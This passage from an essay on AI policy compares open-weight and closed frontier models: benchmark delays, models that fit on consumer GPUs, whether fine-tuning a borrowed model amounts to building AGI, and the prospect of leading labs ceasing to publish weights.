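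| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| General ability, models that run on one gaming card | 6–12 months | August 2025 |

The four-month delay corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The figure for gaming cards is more than a year old, but Epoch AI's scores allow a rough update. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9. Compressed to 4 bits each, its 35 billion parameters would take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on an RTX 5090. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 144.7 six months earlier, and o3 147.3 ten months earlier. The comparison slightly favours the small model, because Epoch AI tested the version on Alibaba's servers, and compression might lower the score. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one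 of the largest open models of 2026.

Test scores probably make the delay look shorter than it is. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so these models may do worse on ordinary work. The longer delays in vision and cybersecurity also suggest that a general index can hide weak areas. For much the same reason, Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* to treating the gap as a single distance. All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use, so they miss any lead developers have in unreleased models.

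The best open models are useful outside tests, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Attackers could also use open models to do harm without training anything themselves. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

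### Whether a borrowed AGI counts

Suppose a developer publishes a model just short of AGI, and a small actor fine-tunes it for $10,000 until it qualifies as AGI. The small actor has in one sense built the first AGI, but if the original model took 10^27 FLOP to train, the finished system took at least that much too. The result would not show that $10,000 of compute is enough to train AGI from scratch.

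For many purposes it doesn't matter who paid to train an AGI. Someone with a copy of its parameters can run it privately, modify it and remove its safety training. A government worried about misuse should treat that person much like someone who trained the model alone. Renting access gives less control, because the provider can refuse requests, keep records and close the account. A small firm that only wants an AGI to do its bookkeeping may not care about the difference.

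Small actors could therefore get AGI through fine-tuning and renting years before they could afford to train one. If open-weight models still trail by the delay Epoch AI measured in May, an open-weight AGI would follow the first AGI by about four months. On the assumptions used earlier, even an actor with $10 million would have to wait 3.6 years to afford a 10^27 FLOP run, not counting experiments.

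### If the leaders stop sharing

The delay could grow quickly if developers stopped publishing their best models, as some already have. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open-weight models, has retreated from releasing them at the frontier, according to VentureBeat. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own servers, at least at first. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model Epoch AI listed that spring, scored 151.6. Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus on its own servers.

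The companies that still publish their models may not be able to afford it forever. In the periods covered by Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent about $6 for every dollar of revenue, and Z.ai spent almost $12. Investors may eventually want them to charge for their best models instead of publishing them. People could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier.

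Small actors could still buy answers from the leaders' models and train on them, as long as the leaders sold access. They would lose that option too if the leaders kept their AGI for internal use. A company would have a strong reason to do this if it earned more by using its AGI to speed up its own research than by serving customers. A small actor would then have to pay for its own pre-training and most of its own experiments, with only published methods, leaks and older models to help.
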